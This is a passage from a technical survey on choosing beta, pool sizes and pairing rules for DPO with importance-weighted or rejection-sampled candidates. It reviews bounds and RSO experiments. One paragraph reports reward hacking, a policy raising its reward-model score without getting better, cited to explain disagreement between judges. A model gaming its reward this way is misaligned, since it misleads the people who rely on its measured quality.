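Third, we take logarithms and average over the target policy, which turns the left-hand side into the KL divergence. Since the logarithm is concave, the average of the logs is at most the log of the average. The average of ρ under the target policy is 1 + CV², which gives the theorem.

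*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also claims a matching lower bound, under which the gap cannot in general shrink faster than 1/n. It supports this with a general argument and a two-response example, but the claim appears to be wrong. The approximate probabilities in the example don't add up to one. For two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1 at β = 1, exact calculation gives a divergence of 0.0066 nats for n = 4 and 0.0015 for n = 8, while the theorem's upper bounds are 0.052 and 0.026. Doubling n therefore cuts the gap to less than a quarter. This is expected because the bias of SNIS shrinks roughly as 1/n and the KL divergence between two nearly equal distributions grows with the square of their difference. The upper bound is valid, but a large value doesn't mean that the actual gap is large.

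Another theorem in the same paper bounds the loss of reward. If no reward is negative and no response is more than M + 1 times as probable under the target policy as under the reference policy, the mean reward of a draw from a pool of n is at most a fraction M/(M + n) below the target policy's mean reward. In the toy case with responses A, B and C at β = 1, M is 2.4, so a pool of eight loses at most 23% of the target policy's mean reward. The actual loss is about 11%.

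### Normally distributed rewards

To see what these bounds mean for a choice of β, suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Multiplying this density by exp(r/β) and normalizing gives the target policy's reward distribution, which is also normal with standard deviation 1 but has a mean 1/β higher. The standard formulas then give KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = 1/(2β²) and CV² = exp(1/β²) − 1.

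| β | Rise in mean reward | KL(π* ‖ π_ref), nats | exp(KL) | 1 + CV² | Bound on KL(π* ‖ π_n), n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 0.61 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 3,000 | 8.9 million | 11.8 |

At β = 1, a pool of 64 is practically as good as the target policy. At β = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that weighting closes at least two-thirds of the two-nat gap between the reference policy and the target policy. In the last two rows, the bound exceeds the gap that plain sampling would leave, so it is not useful. At β = 0.25, for example, this happens because typical responses of the target policy score four standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, a level the reference policy reaches about once in 32,000 responses.

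If the within-prompt standard deviation is s instead of 1, the relevant row is the one for β/s. For example, β = 0.5 with s = 2 gives β/s = 0.25, which is the bottom row.

Real rewards are not exactly normal, and for very small β the result depends on the extreme upper tail. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a version of the theorem holds for any distribution: a β of at least 1/log(1 + 4nε) keeps the divergence below ε. For n = 64 and ε = 0.1, this requires a β of about 0.31. Practitioners use much lower values. Rowan and Khisti, for example, weight reasoning steps with rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 0.05, where this worst-case formula would require about 120 million candidates to guarantee a divergence below one nat. Their system still performs competitively on reasoning tasks, so its performance at that β presumably comes from approximating best-of-n and depends little on being close to the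 target policy.

The same paper on soft best-of-n sampling also finds that, if the reward averages independent contributions from m tokens, the number of whole responses needed for a fixed gain in reward grows exponentially with m. In the normal example, averaging over more tokens narrows the spread of rewards, so the same gain amounts to more standard deviations. The paper notes that real tokens are not independent and real rewards are not additive. Even so, β should be set by the spread of rewards that the reference policy actually produces.

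### The ceiling of log n

A pool limits how far selection can move the data, whatever the weights. A response can only be selected if it is in the pool. Each of the n draws produces response y with probability q(y), where q is the proposal, so the pool contains y with probability at most n·q(y). One selected response per pool therefore satisfies

$$\pi_n(y)\le n\,q(y)\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,q)\le\log n.$$

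The ceiling is 2.1 nats for 8 candidates, 4.2 for 64 and 6.9 for 1,024. Each doubling of the generation compute adds 0.69 nats. The argument doesn't depend on how the selection works, so it holds for any rule that picks one member of the pool, including best-of-n and soft best-of-n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give best-of-n's maximum divergence from the reference policy as log n − 1 + 1/n, about one nat below the ceiling. For 64 candidates, this is 3.2 nats. Soft best-of-n has a second limit. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that the distribution of the drawn response never diverges further from the reference policy than the target policy does. In the normal example at β = 1, selection therefore moves the data by at most 0.5 nats, even with a thousand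 candidates.

Phan and colleagues also give an easy way to estimate the distance, using log n minus the entropy of the weights in each pool. The average of this quantity over pools is an upper bound on KL(π_n ‖ π_ref), and exceeds KL(π* ‖ π_ref) by at most log 2, about 0.69 nats. For the eight-candidate pool, the quantity is 0.47 at β = 1, 1.04 at β = 0.5 and 2.04 at β = 0.1, where it is close to its maximum of log 8, about 2.08. In their synthetic tests, averaging over 16 pools was enough for a reliable upper bound, and averaging over 64 pools closely tracked the true average.

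The ceiling also yields a lower bound on the gap to the target policy, and this one is sound. Since π_n(y) is at most n·π_ref(y) for candidates from the reference policy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_n)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\log n.$$

At β = 0.25 with normally distributed rewards and 64 candidates, the distribution of the drawn response is at least 8 − 4.2 = 3.8 nats from the target. The best of 64 candidates scores on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so no weighting can raise the average reward of the selected responses to the target policy's average, which is 4 standard deviations above the mean.

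This ceiling does not limit the trained policy in the same way. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the selected responses would ideally produce π_n itself, so the ceiling would apply. DPO does not imitate, and its loss does not cap either log-ratio according to how often a response was selected. With γ = 0.05, a gap of 20 nats between the two log-ratios gives an implicit-reward margin of only one, at which the pair's gradient weight is still more than half its initial value. The loss alone would therefore let a preferred response become far more than 64 times as probable as it was. The model also generalises, so if the preferred responses to thousands of prompts share a trait, it can learn to show that trait more strongly than any response in any pool did. So log n measures how far the data have moved, and the policy's distance from the reference policy has to be measured on fresh responses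 after training.

### Two rules for the number of candidates

The last lower bound reaches zero when n equals exp(KL(π* ‖ π_ref)). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that importance sampling in general needs close to this many samples. Let L be the divergence and ρ the ratio of target to proposal probability. About exp(L) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates if log ρ stays close to its average L for typical draws from the target. If log ρ typically varies by s around L, exp(L) times a moderate power of e^s suffices, and exp(L) divided by such a power does not. They prove this for SNIS as well as for ordinary importance sampling.

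The older rule, based on the variance of the weights, requires n to be well above 1 + CV². *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives it from the worst-case error for bounded quantities and notes that CV² is the chi-squared divergence between target and proposal. The variance rule never requires fewer samples than the KL rule, since exp(KL) is at most 1 + CV², and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the difference between the two can be arbitrarily large. A rare, enormous weight can dominate the variance, which averages the weights themselves, but it has less effect on the KL divergence, which averages their logarithms.

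Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the difference with coin flips. Suppose the proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL rule gives a sample size of about 3,700, and the variance rule gives 2.8 million. In the normal-reward table, the figures at β = 0.25 are 3,000 and 8.9 million.

The KL rule is more relevant for choosing pair members, because pair building only needs most draws to look like draws from the target policy. The variance matters for keeping an estimate's average squared error small, since rare large errors count heavily in that average. But with pools this small, exp(L) is not a sharp threshold. For normal rewards, log ρ has a standard deviation of 1/β, which at β = 0.5 is 2, as large as L. Adding one standard deviation to L as a safety margin raises the requirement from 7 candidates to 55 at β = 0.5,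 and from 90 to about 1,800 at β = 1/3. A pool of 64 therefore supports a β down to roughly half the standard deviation of the rewards, and not much lower.

### Setting β and n from a pilot batch

Nobody can apply either rule directly, because L and CV are unknown for a real target policy. A pilot batch supplies estimates, but the worst pools can produce the most favorable ones. For normally distributed rewards, a very large pool has an effective sample size of n·exp(−1/β²). With 64 candidates at β = 0.25, this formula gives far less than 1, the minimum for any actual pool. The effective sample size computed from a real pool of 64 is higher because the pool almost never contains the responses that cause the variance.

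Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance, without self-normalisation, has this defect. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the sample will very probably pass the test, however far apart the target and the proposal are. They suspect but have not proved that self-normalised versions, the family that includes the effective sample size, fail similarly. They recommend using the average share of the largest weight in the pool instead, and suggest treating n as sufficient when that share is below, say, 0.01. This measure did much better in their coin example, though it isn't foolproof either. Suppose the target policy gives half its probability to one response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples, and spreads the rest as the reference policy does. Nearly every pool will then have equal weights and a perfect effective sample size, but will lack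 the response that holds half of the target's probability.

The procedure below therefore combines several checks. Its pool sizes and cut-offs are reasonable starting points, with no experiment on DPO behind them.

1. Take about 200 prompts and draw 256 responses to each, with the decoding settings planned for the main run. Score all 51,200 responses. Every later step reuses these scores.
2. Compute the standard deviation s of the rewards within each prompt, and average it over prompts. Try values of β from s, which aims about one standard deviation above the reference policy, down to s/3.
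3. Cut each pool of 256 at random into smaller pools of 8, 16, 32 and 64. For every combination of β and n, compute the effective sample size, the largest weight, the weighted mean reward, and log n minus the entropy of the weights, and average each over pools.
4. Drop combinations in which the weights concentrate too much. The 0.01 threshold is too strict here, because even equal weights only pass it with more than 100 candidates. An effective sample size of at least 3 keeps the chance that two draws coincide to a third. Look at the worst tenth of the prompts too, since one β for the whole dataset acts more aggressively on prompts with widely spread rewards.
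5. For each β, see how the weighted mean reward grows with n. Its average over pools is the expected reward of one drawn response. If it still climbs noticeably from 64 to 256 candidates, the smaller pools are missing part of the target policy, and either n or β has to rise. Also compare log n minus the entropy with log n. If the two nearly coincide, the pool size rather than β is limiting the selection.
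6. From the remaining combinations, pick an n that the budget allows for the full set of prompts, and train short runs at two or three values of β. The pilot only tests how well the pool represents the target policy. Whether that policy is worth reaching depends on the reward model, so an independent judge should compare the runs. If the reward model is doubtful, prefer the larger β. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, show that the KL-regularised optimum also maximises the worst-case reward over a limited set of reward errors, and a larger β allows for larger errors. The nearest published test of β with the DPO loss is Liu and colleagues' sweep for RSO.

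## Turning weighted candidates into preference pairs

DPO trains on pairs of responses. The weights determine how much each candidate should count but not which candidates to compare, and different pairing rules produce very different training data from the same weights. No published experiment seems to have compared rules for drawing DPO pairs with SNIS weights; the closest experiments are on RSO. The theory in this section covers DPO with pairs from any source, so it applies to this method, though mostly under strong simplifications.

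### Six rules on one pool

The earlier pool of eight candidates has scores from 2.0 down to −1.5. At β = 0.5, the top three have weights of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09. The table shows the pairs that six rules would produce from this pool.

| Rule | Chance of picking the top two | Average gap in score | Average score of the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uniform draws (no weighting) | 4% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
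| Two weighted draws, repeated until they differ | 55% | 0.79 | 1.53 |
| Two weighted draws without replacement | 59% | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| RSO's rejection sampler, stopped at two | 69% | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| One weighted draw, one uniform draw from the rest | 12% | 1.80 | 0.88 |
| Best against worst | 0% | 3.50 | 0.25 |

The most literal rule is to draw two candidates independently by weight, as if sampling two responses from the target policy. In this pool, 46% of attempts pick the same candidate twice, so one has to repeat both draws until the candidates differ. A pair's probability is then proportional to the product of its two weights, so 55% of the usable pairs consist of the two best candidates, which are only 0.5 apart.

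Drawing without replacement avoids the wasted attempts by removing the first candidate drawn, rescaling the remaining weights and drawing again. Once the best candidate is gone, the second-best has 63% of the remaining weight, so this rule picks the top two slightly more often. An easy way to implement it is to add independent Gumbel noise to each candidate's r/β and keep the two candidates with the largest sums.

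One can also train on all 28 possible pairs instead of drawing from them, multiplying each pair's loss by the product of its weights. This gives the average result of repeating the weighted draws endlessly, so it removes the randomness of drawing pairs. It takes more compute per prompt, because the policy has to compute probabilities for eight responses instead of two. However, it doesn't make the data more varied. The top-two pair still has 55% of the total weight, and by the effective-sample-size formula the 28 pairs are equivalent to about 2.8 equally weighted ones.

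Pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one, as Lanchantin and colleagues do, uses only the order of the scores, so β has no effect on which pair is chosen. The pool size n determines how extreme the pairs are. This method gives the widest score gap the pool allows, but the reward model's errors are also likely to be largest at the two ends of the pool. Picking the top response favours both good responses and ones the reward model overrates.

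Whatever the rule, one should discard pairs of identical texts, but only after weighting the full pool, duplicates included.

The two responses in a typical weighted pair have similar scores, so the outcome of a comparison is nearly even. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of its comparisons, against 97% for a lead of 3.5. The reward model is therefore probably less reliable on these pairs than its average accuracy suggests. But if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, close pairs are statistically more useful. The information that one label carries about the gap between two rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. That is 0.235 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.028 for a gap of 3.5, since little can be learned about the size of the gap from an almost certain outcome. This advantage largely disappears when the label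 only records which score was higher. A larger β gives more varied pairs. At β = 1, the top two responses make up 26% of the distinct weighted pairs instead of 55%.

### How RSO selects responses

Rejection sampling turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by throwing some of them away. It needs a constant M such that M·π_ref(y | x) is at least π*(y | x) for every response y. It draws y from the reference policy π_ref and keeps it with probability π*(y | x)/(M·π_ref(y | x)). The kept responses follow the target policy π* exactly.

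For the target policy, Liu and colleagues show that this probability takes a simple form. The ratio π*/π_ref equals exp(r/β)/Z(x), so the smallest valid M is exp(r_max/β)/Z(x), where r_max is the highest reward of any response. Dividing one by the other cancels Z(x):

$$\Pr(\text{accept }y)=\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

Nobody knows the highest reward over all possible responses, so RSO uses the highest in the candidate pool. The algorithm then runs in rounds.

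1. Find the highest reward among the candidates that remain in the pool.
2. Go through these candidates one by one. For each, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and accept the candidate if the number is below exp((r − r_max)/β).
3. Take the accepted candidates out of the pool. If there are still too few, start another round. Stop as soon as the required number is reached.

The best remaining candidate has an acceptance probability of exp(0) = 1, so every round accepts at least one response unless the algorithm has already reached its quota. Reversing the comparison in code is an easy error to make and would fill the training data with poor responses. Checking that the top candidate always passes catches this mistake.

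In the eight-candidate pool at β = 0.5, the first-round acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on down to 0.001. These are the SNIS weights divided by the largest weight, so a complete first round of rejection sampling favours the same candidates as SNIS, by the same ratios. SNIS makes a fixed number of draws, while the number of candidates that a rejection round accepts varies, with an average of 1.6 here.

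The later rounds make RSO favor high-scoring responses more than β alone would. Once the best candidate has left the pool, the maximum score drops, and RSO always accepts the second-best when it reaches it. This is why RSO's rule picks the top two 69% of the time in the table, compared with 59% for weighted draws without replacement. The effect depends on how many responses RSO must select. If 64 scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first round at β = 0.5 accepts about four on average, so selecting eight usually takes more rounds with lower thresholds.

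RSO also returns only distinct responses, because its published code stores candidates by their text. A response that the reference policy generated six times counts once. This hardly matters for long responses, but it would underweight common answers when responses are short. Liu and colleagues prove that the accepted responses follow the target policy as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With a finite pool, RSO's draws are approximate, like SNIS draws.

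### RSO's results

Liu and colleagues tested the sampler with a 770-million-parameter T5-large policy on Reddit TL;DR, which contains forum posts to summarise, and the helpfulness part of AnthropicHH, which contains conversations with an AI assistant. For each prompt, they drew 64 candidates from the SFT policy, cut them to 8 by rejection sampling at β = 0.5, paired the 8 at random and used the reward model to label the four pairs. They trained with the DPO loss at γ = 0.05.

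The researchers compared RSO with two alternatives that used the same loss. One trained directly on the human preference dataset, whose responses came from other models. The other used unweighted sampled pairs, which the reward model labelled as it did for RSO. The main judge, called AutoSxS, was the language model PaLM 2-L. It compared each output with the dataset's own target text eight times, four of them with the order of the two texts swapped. Human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk also saw the three systems' responses side by side and chose the best.

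| Training pairs | TL;DR: AutoSxS win rate | TL;DR: chosen by raters | AnthropicHH: AutoSxS win rate | AnthropicHH: chosen by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference dataset | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Unweighted sampled pairs | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

On AnthropicHH, most of the gain came from replacing human pairs with unweighted sampled pairs, which added almost 16 points. Rejection sampling added 1.4 more. On TL;DR, rejection sampling contributed 2.8 of the 4.1 points gained. RSO beat unweighted pairs in all eleven comparisons that the paper reports with AutoSxS, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. These comparisons cover three loss functions, an 11-billion-parameter policy and a transfer test on news articles, but they share much of their data and method, so they are far from independent. The smallest gains also warrant caution, because what appears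 to be the same run with unweighted pairs on TL;DR has a win rate of 69.0% in one table and 68.5% in another, with no explanation.

RSO's advantage is clearer in the human ratings than in the AutoSxS results, but the two evaluations rank the alternatives differently. On TL;DR, raters chose the model trained on human pairs twice as often as the one trained on unweighted pairs, although AutoSxS scored the human-pair model slightly lower. Average quality ratings on a five-point scale differed less than these choices, at 4.02 for RSO, 3.84 for human pairs and 3.74 for unweighted pairs.

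Two other baselines show the value of including a rejected response. One fine-tuned the policy to imitate the best candidate for each prompt and won 53.8% of comparisons on TL;DR. The other imitated every candidate above a reward threshold and won 34.4%. Both fell well short of the 69.0% for unweighted pairs, even though they also used the reward model to select good text.

#### Temperature and tournament ablations

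To test the sampling temperature, Liu and colleagues kept γ at 0.05 and ran RSO on TL;DR with β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. At β = 0 the sampler takes the highest-scoring responses, and at β = 5 it picks almost at random. The best setting was 0.5. They scored the resulting policies with the training reward model, so it is somewhat surprising that choosing only top-scoring responses did not produce the highest-scoring policy. That is consistent with the concern about pairs that are too similar, but the sweep doesn't isolate the cause, and four values on one dataset can't locate the optimum precisely. In a similar sweep of γ over 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, the best value was 0.05.

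The number of candidates could also explain the result of the main comparison, since RSO had 64 per prompt to choose from and the unweighted alternative had 8. A second ablation on TL;DR addresses this by varying both the number of responses and the way they are paired. Random pairing turns n responses into n/2 pairs. A tournament then keeps pairing the winners until one response remains, which produces n − 1 pairs in total, and good responses appear in more of them.

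| Responses used per prompt | AutoSxS, random pairs | AutoSxS, tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 8 unweighted | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| 64 unweighted | 68.8% | 71.1% |
| 8 chosen by RSO from 64 | 71.9% | 71.7% |

Randomly pairing all 64 candidates into 32 pairs barely helped, so RSO's advantage doesn't come from more text alone. But a tournament over the 64 closed most of the gap with RSO. Rejection sampling therefore seems to help because it concentrates training on high-reward responses, and a cruder way of doing so works almost as well. Adding a tournament to RSO raised the win rate measured by the training reward model from 92.4% to 93.4% but didn't improve the AutoSxS result. RSO was still more efficient in training, because it used 4 pairs per prompt while the 64-response tournament used 63.

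### A re-run that found no clear advantage

Pandey and colleagues reran RSO as a baseline for their own algorithm, with different models and 95% confidence intervals. Their policy for AnthropicHH was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Both RSO and the unweighted alternative trained on 32 sampled responses per prompt, in 16 pairs. The figures are win rates against the dataset's reference responses.

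| Dataset and judge | Human pairs | Unweighted sampled pairs | RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnthropicHH, training reward model | 54.6 ± 1.4% | 87.4 ± 0.9% | 84.6 ± 1.0% |
| AnthropicHH, LLM judge | 67.0 ± 1.3% | 66.7 ± 1.3% | 67.2 ± 1.3% |
| TL;DR, training reward model | 86.7 ± 0.8% | 90.9 ± 0.7% | 91.2 ± 0.7% |
| TL;DR, LLM judge | 60.3 ± 1.2% | 60.6 ± 1.2% | 60.4 ± 1.2% |

The training reward model scored RSO below unweighted pairs on AnthropicHH, and the other three comparisons show no meaningful difference. GPT-4's head-to-head judgments on 500 prompts also suggest no clear advantage for RSO. Pandey and colleagues' own algorithm beat RSO on 44% of the AnthropicHH prompts and lost on 20%, and it beat unweighted pairs on 45% and lost on 20%. If RSO were clearly better than unweighted pairs, it should have done better against that algorithm.

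Even the large benefit of sampled pairs over human pairs disappears here when the LLM, Mixtral-8x7B, is the judge. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between the two judges to reward hacking, meaning that the policy learned to score higher with the reward model without getting better.

This doesn't cleanly refute RSO, because the paper reports neither the β of its rejection sampler nor the number of candidates from which it chose the 32 responses. If the pool held little more than 32, the sampler could reject almost none of them. If it held exactly 32, drawing without replacement would return the whole pool, and the two baselines would differ only in how they pair the responses. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, selected one candidate in eight. The two papers also used different policies, reward models and judges. Together they suggest that selecting pairs by reward can help by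 a few points, though not necessarily in every setup.

### Do the pairs have to come from the target policy?

As noted earlier, RSO's claim that maximum likelihood requires pairs from the target policy is too strong, because DPO only models which of two given responses wins. To make this precise, let μ(y₁, y₂) be the probability that the selection rule produces a given pair. With unlimited data, the DPO loss for one prompt is

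$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{y_1,y_2}\mu(y_1,y_2)\,H\big(p^*(y_1,y_2),\,p_\theta(y_1,y_2)\big),$$

where p* is the true probability that y₁ beats y₂, p_θ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give, and H is the cross-entropy between the two. For any single pair, H is smallest when p_θ equals p*. When γ = β, the target policy achieves this for every pair at once. Changing μ changes how much each pair contributes, but no choice of μ can make a different policy better than one that is already optimal on all of them. Liu and colleagues themselves remark that the preference equation does not depend on the distribution of the two responses.

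RSO's own settings also don't fit the strict version of the claim. If γ differs from β and labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss is minimized by the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/γ). RSO samples its responses at β = 0.5 and trains with γ = 0.05, so its pairs come from a distribution much closer to π_ref than the policy that minimizes its loss.

Several conditions limit the result. If the policy is not flexible enough to match all the preferences, μ determines which errors it makes. The selection rule may depend on the responses and their scores but not on the random outcome of the comparison. For example, discarding pairs in which the lower-scoring response won would make the remaining preferences look more certain than they are. The pairs must also cover the responses that matter.

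Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the loss does not determine a unique policy when the data leaves out some possible responses. If a policy minimises the loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability over other responses in any way, without changing the loss. Training on eight candidates therefore fixes at most the ratios among their probabilities. It does not determine their total probability, or whether the rest goes to good or bad text. The PPO objective does not leave this open, because it counts every response that the policy might write.

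The pairing rule affects even the ratios between responses within the pool. Splitting eight responses into four separate pairs, as in RSO, compares A with B and C with D but never A with C. A tournament connects all eight with seven comparisons. Pairing only the best response with the worst leaves out the other six.

In practice, language models partly fill these gaps by generalising. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and measured how the probabilities of other responses to the prompt changed. Unrelated responses kept almost the same probability, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more probable. The training pairs therefore don't need to cover every possible sentence, although no theorem guarantees that models will generalise in the right direction.

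### How the choice of pairs affects a finite training run

Real training uses a limited number of pairs and stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, so μ can have a large effect on the trained policy. In this setting, there is some theoretical support for weighted pairs and some for unweighted ones.

#### The first training step

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy and gives every response an even chance of winning. The expected push from a pair is then proportional to σ(r₁ − r₂) − ½ times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For small reward gaps, σ(z) − ½ is about z/4. Averaging over two independent draws from the reference policy gives

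$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-r_2)(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2))\big]=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)].$$

With unweighted pairs, DPO initially moves the policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, as a policy-gradient method would. The KL penalty doesn't alter this direction, because its gradient is zero at the reference policy.

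Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) study how to choose pairs so that this alignment lasts as the policy changes. In *PILAF*, their sampler draws both responses in some pairs from the current policy. In the others, it draws one response from a version of the policy tilted towards its own implicit reward and the other from a version tilted away from it. They prove that, with these pairs, the gradient of a slightly reweighted DPO loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, apart from a second-order error.

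At the start of training the implicit reward is zero for every response, so both tilted versions equal the reference policy. By this theorem, the offline method should use unweighted pairs, because it chooses all its pairs at that point. Feng and colleagues' sampler differs from unweighted sampling only when new responses come from a changed policy. In that setting, they report savings of more than 40% in annotation and computation with iterative DPO.

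#### Good responses that lose too often

A theorem by Kim and colleagues shows a drawback of drawing both responses by weight. It compares each response's true chance of beating the responses it is paired with in the data to the chance implied by the current policy. One gradient step raises the response's probability if the true chance is higher and lowers it if the true chance is lower. The size of the change is proportional to the difference between the two chances and to how often the response appears in the data. The theorem does not account for how updating one response affects similar ones.

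The second part of the theorem favours weighting, because high-reward responses appear more often and so receive larger updates. But weighting also pairs them with stronger responses. In the eight-candidate pool, the second-best response scores 1.5, well above the average of 0.25, and the target policy at β = 0.5 makes it almost twice as probable as the reference policy does. The policy being trained starts by giving it a 50% chance of winning each comparison. With unweighted pairs, it wins 76% of its comparisons on average, so the first step makes it more probable. With weighted pairs, it is paired with the best response 82% of the time and wins only 43% of its comparisons, so the first step makes it less probable.

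Later steps would eventually correct this if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, since the loss still has the same minimum, but a short run might stop before then. If the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, the second-best response loses the full 82%, so the early updates push against it much more strongly. Pairing one weighted draw with one uniform draw largely avoids the problem, because most opponents are then ordinary responses.

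#### Which errors reduce the final reward

A result from Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, gives a more direct reason to use the target policy for one side of the pair. Let δ be the error in a pair's implicit reward gap, which is the true gap r(y) − r(y′) minus the gap that the policy currently implies. They show that

$$V^*-V^\theta\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\;y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\delta(y,y')\big],$$

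where V is the value of the KL-regularised objective, for the target policy on the left and for the trained policy on the right of the minus sign. The errors that cost reward are those between a response that the target policy would write and one that the current policy would write.

Shi and colleagues offer this as an alternative explanation of why RSO's sampling helps, since the sampling moves the data towards the target policy. But taken literally, the bound concerns pairs with one response from the target policy and one from the current policy. The current policy is the reference policy when offline training begins, so the matching rule would pair one weighted draw with one unweighted draw, instead of two weighted draws. As training proceeds, draws from the reference policy represent the current policy less and less well, and a fixed pool can't correct that.

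#### Speed of convergence

Shi and colleagues also study how fast DPO reaches its optimum. In their simplified setting, each response has its own adjustable parameter, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training uses exact gradients. They prove that if both responses are drawn uniformly, the error δ is at most 0.588^T after T steps. They also give an example with three responses in which uniform sampling shrinks the error by only a roughly constant factor per step. With a mixed sampler, the upper bound is 0.5^(2^T − 1), so the number of correct digits about doubles with each step. After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling and less than one in a billion for the mixed sampler.

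The reason lies in the slope of the logistic function. DPO compares probabilities of winning, but the errors that need correcting are in the rewards. Where two responses are far apart, the logistic curve is flat, and an error in the reward gap hardly changes the probability. Such pairs therefore receive too small a correction. One can compensate by sampling each pair in proportion to the inverse slope,

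$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z},\qquad z=r(y)-r(y').$$

The constant 2 corresponds to uniform pairs, and the exponentials correspond to pairs in which one response is drawn with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r). The faster sampler therefore draws pairs with very different values of r more often, while two weighted draws mostly produce pairs with similar values.

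This supports pairing best against worst less strongly than it seems to. With rewards between 0 and 1, a pair with the largest possible reward gap gets only 27% more weight than a tie, and half or nearly half of the pairs are still sampled uniformly. Exact gradients are also unavailable in practice. Shi and colleagues prove that, with noisy gradients, their mixed samplers reduce the error to a small multiple of the noise, but they leave open whether uniform sampling does worse.

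#### Sampling only the preferred response more carefully

Kim and colleagues also analyse pairs that combine the best of K draws with one plain draw. In their toy model, the response is a single number, the reward falls with the squared distance from the right answer, and the policy is a normal distribution. When the policy's average answer is far from the right one, measured in the policy's own standard deviations, best-of-K pairs carry more statistical information than plain pairs about how to correct it. Once the policy is close, they carry at least a quarter less. The same proposition gives only an upper bound on the size of the gradient, so it can't show that the gradient grows.

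This suggests that strong selection helps most when the reference policy is poor, and that the benefit fades as the policy improves. That would fit with how gains from selection tend to vary between setups, although a one-dimensional toy example can't confirm the connection.

#### Tests on language models

The experiments accompanying these theories are closer to practice, but most do not separate the effect of pair selection from that of fresh responses. Kim and colleagues provide the most relevant offline test. They took a public preference dataset and replaced each preferred response with the best of several new ones, as scored by a reward model. The new responses came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already trained with SFT, that they used as their starting point. The policy trained on the improved pairs won 52.7% of comparisons against the policy trained on the original pairs.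 This gain is small, and it could be due to the new responses being better, to their coming from the model itself, or to both.

Shi and colleagues compared their mixed sampler with plain sampling over three rounds of training, generating new responses in each round. On the Safe-RLHF dataset, the final policy trained with the mixed sampler beat the reference model on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for plain sampling from the current policy and 73.3% for plain sampling from the reference policy. On a second dataset, the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%, but the first two were too close to distinguish across three random seeds. Most of the improvement came from sampling the current policy, which an offline method cannot do, and the mixed sampler added about 1 to 2.5 points. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the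 results.

### Choosing a rule

Neither the experiments nor the theory establish a best rule for forming pairs with SNIS weights. Since the pool and its scores already exist, testing another rule requires one more training run but no new generation. Unweighted pairs are the natural baseline for measuring any benefit from weighting, because they start training in the right direction and match RSO in the only independent re-run. Pairing one weighted draw with one uniform draw is a reasonable first alternative, because it raises the quality of one side while keeping the gap wide. Pairing two weighted draws needs more care, particularly at small β.

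Before training, it helps to compute each rule's average score gap, average response score, and the share of the pool's candidates that appear in at least one pair. If most gaps are smaller than the reward model's typical error, the labels will be mostly noise. One can estimate that error by scoring the same responses with a second reward model and checking how often the two disagree on close pairs. Requiring a minimum gap then removes the least reliable comparisons. Because this filter depends only on the scores, it leaves the ideal optimum unchanged as long as the remaining pairs still connect the responses. However, in the eight-candidate pool at β = 0.5, a minimum gap of 1.0 would discard 63% of the weighted pairs.

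## Training on the pairs and on whole groups of candidates

The labels on the pairs determine which policy the DPO loss leads to. The loss can also use a whole pool of candidates at once instead of two at a time. The derivations in this section apply directly to DPO on importance-sampled responses, but the experiments are from closely related methods, none of which uses SNIS weights to select DPO pairs.

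### How labels determine the optimum

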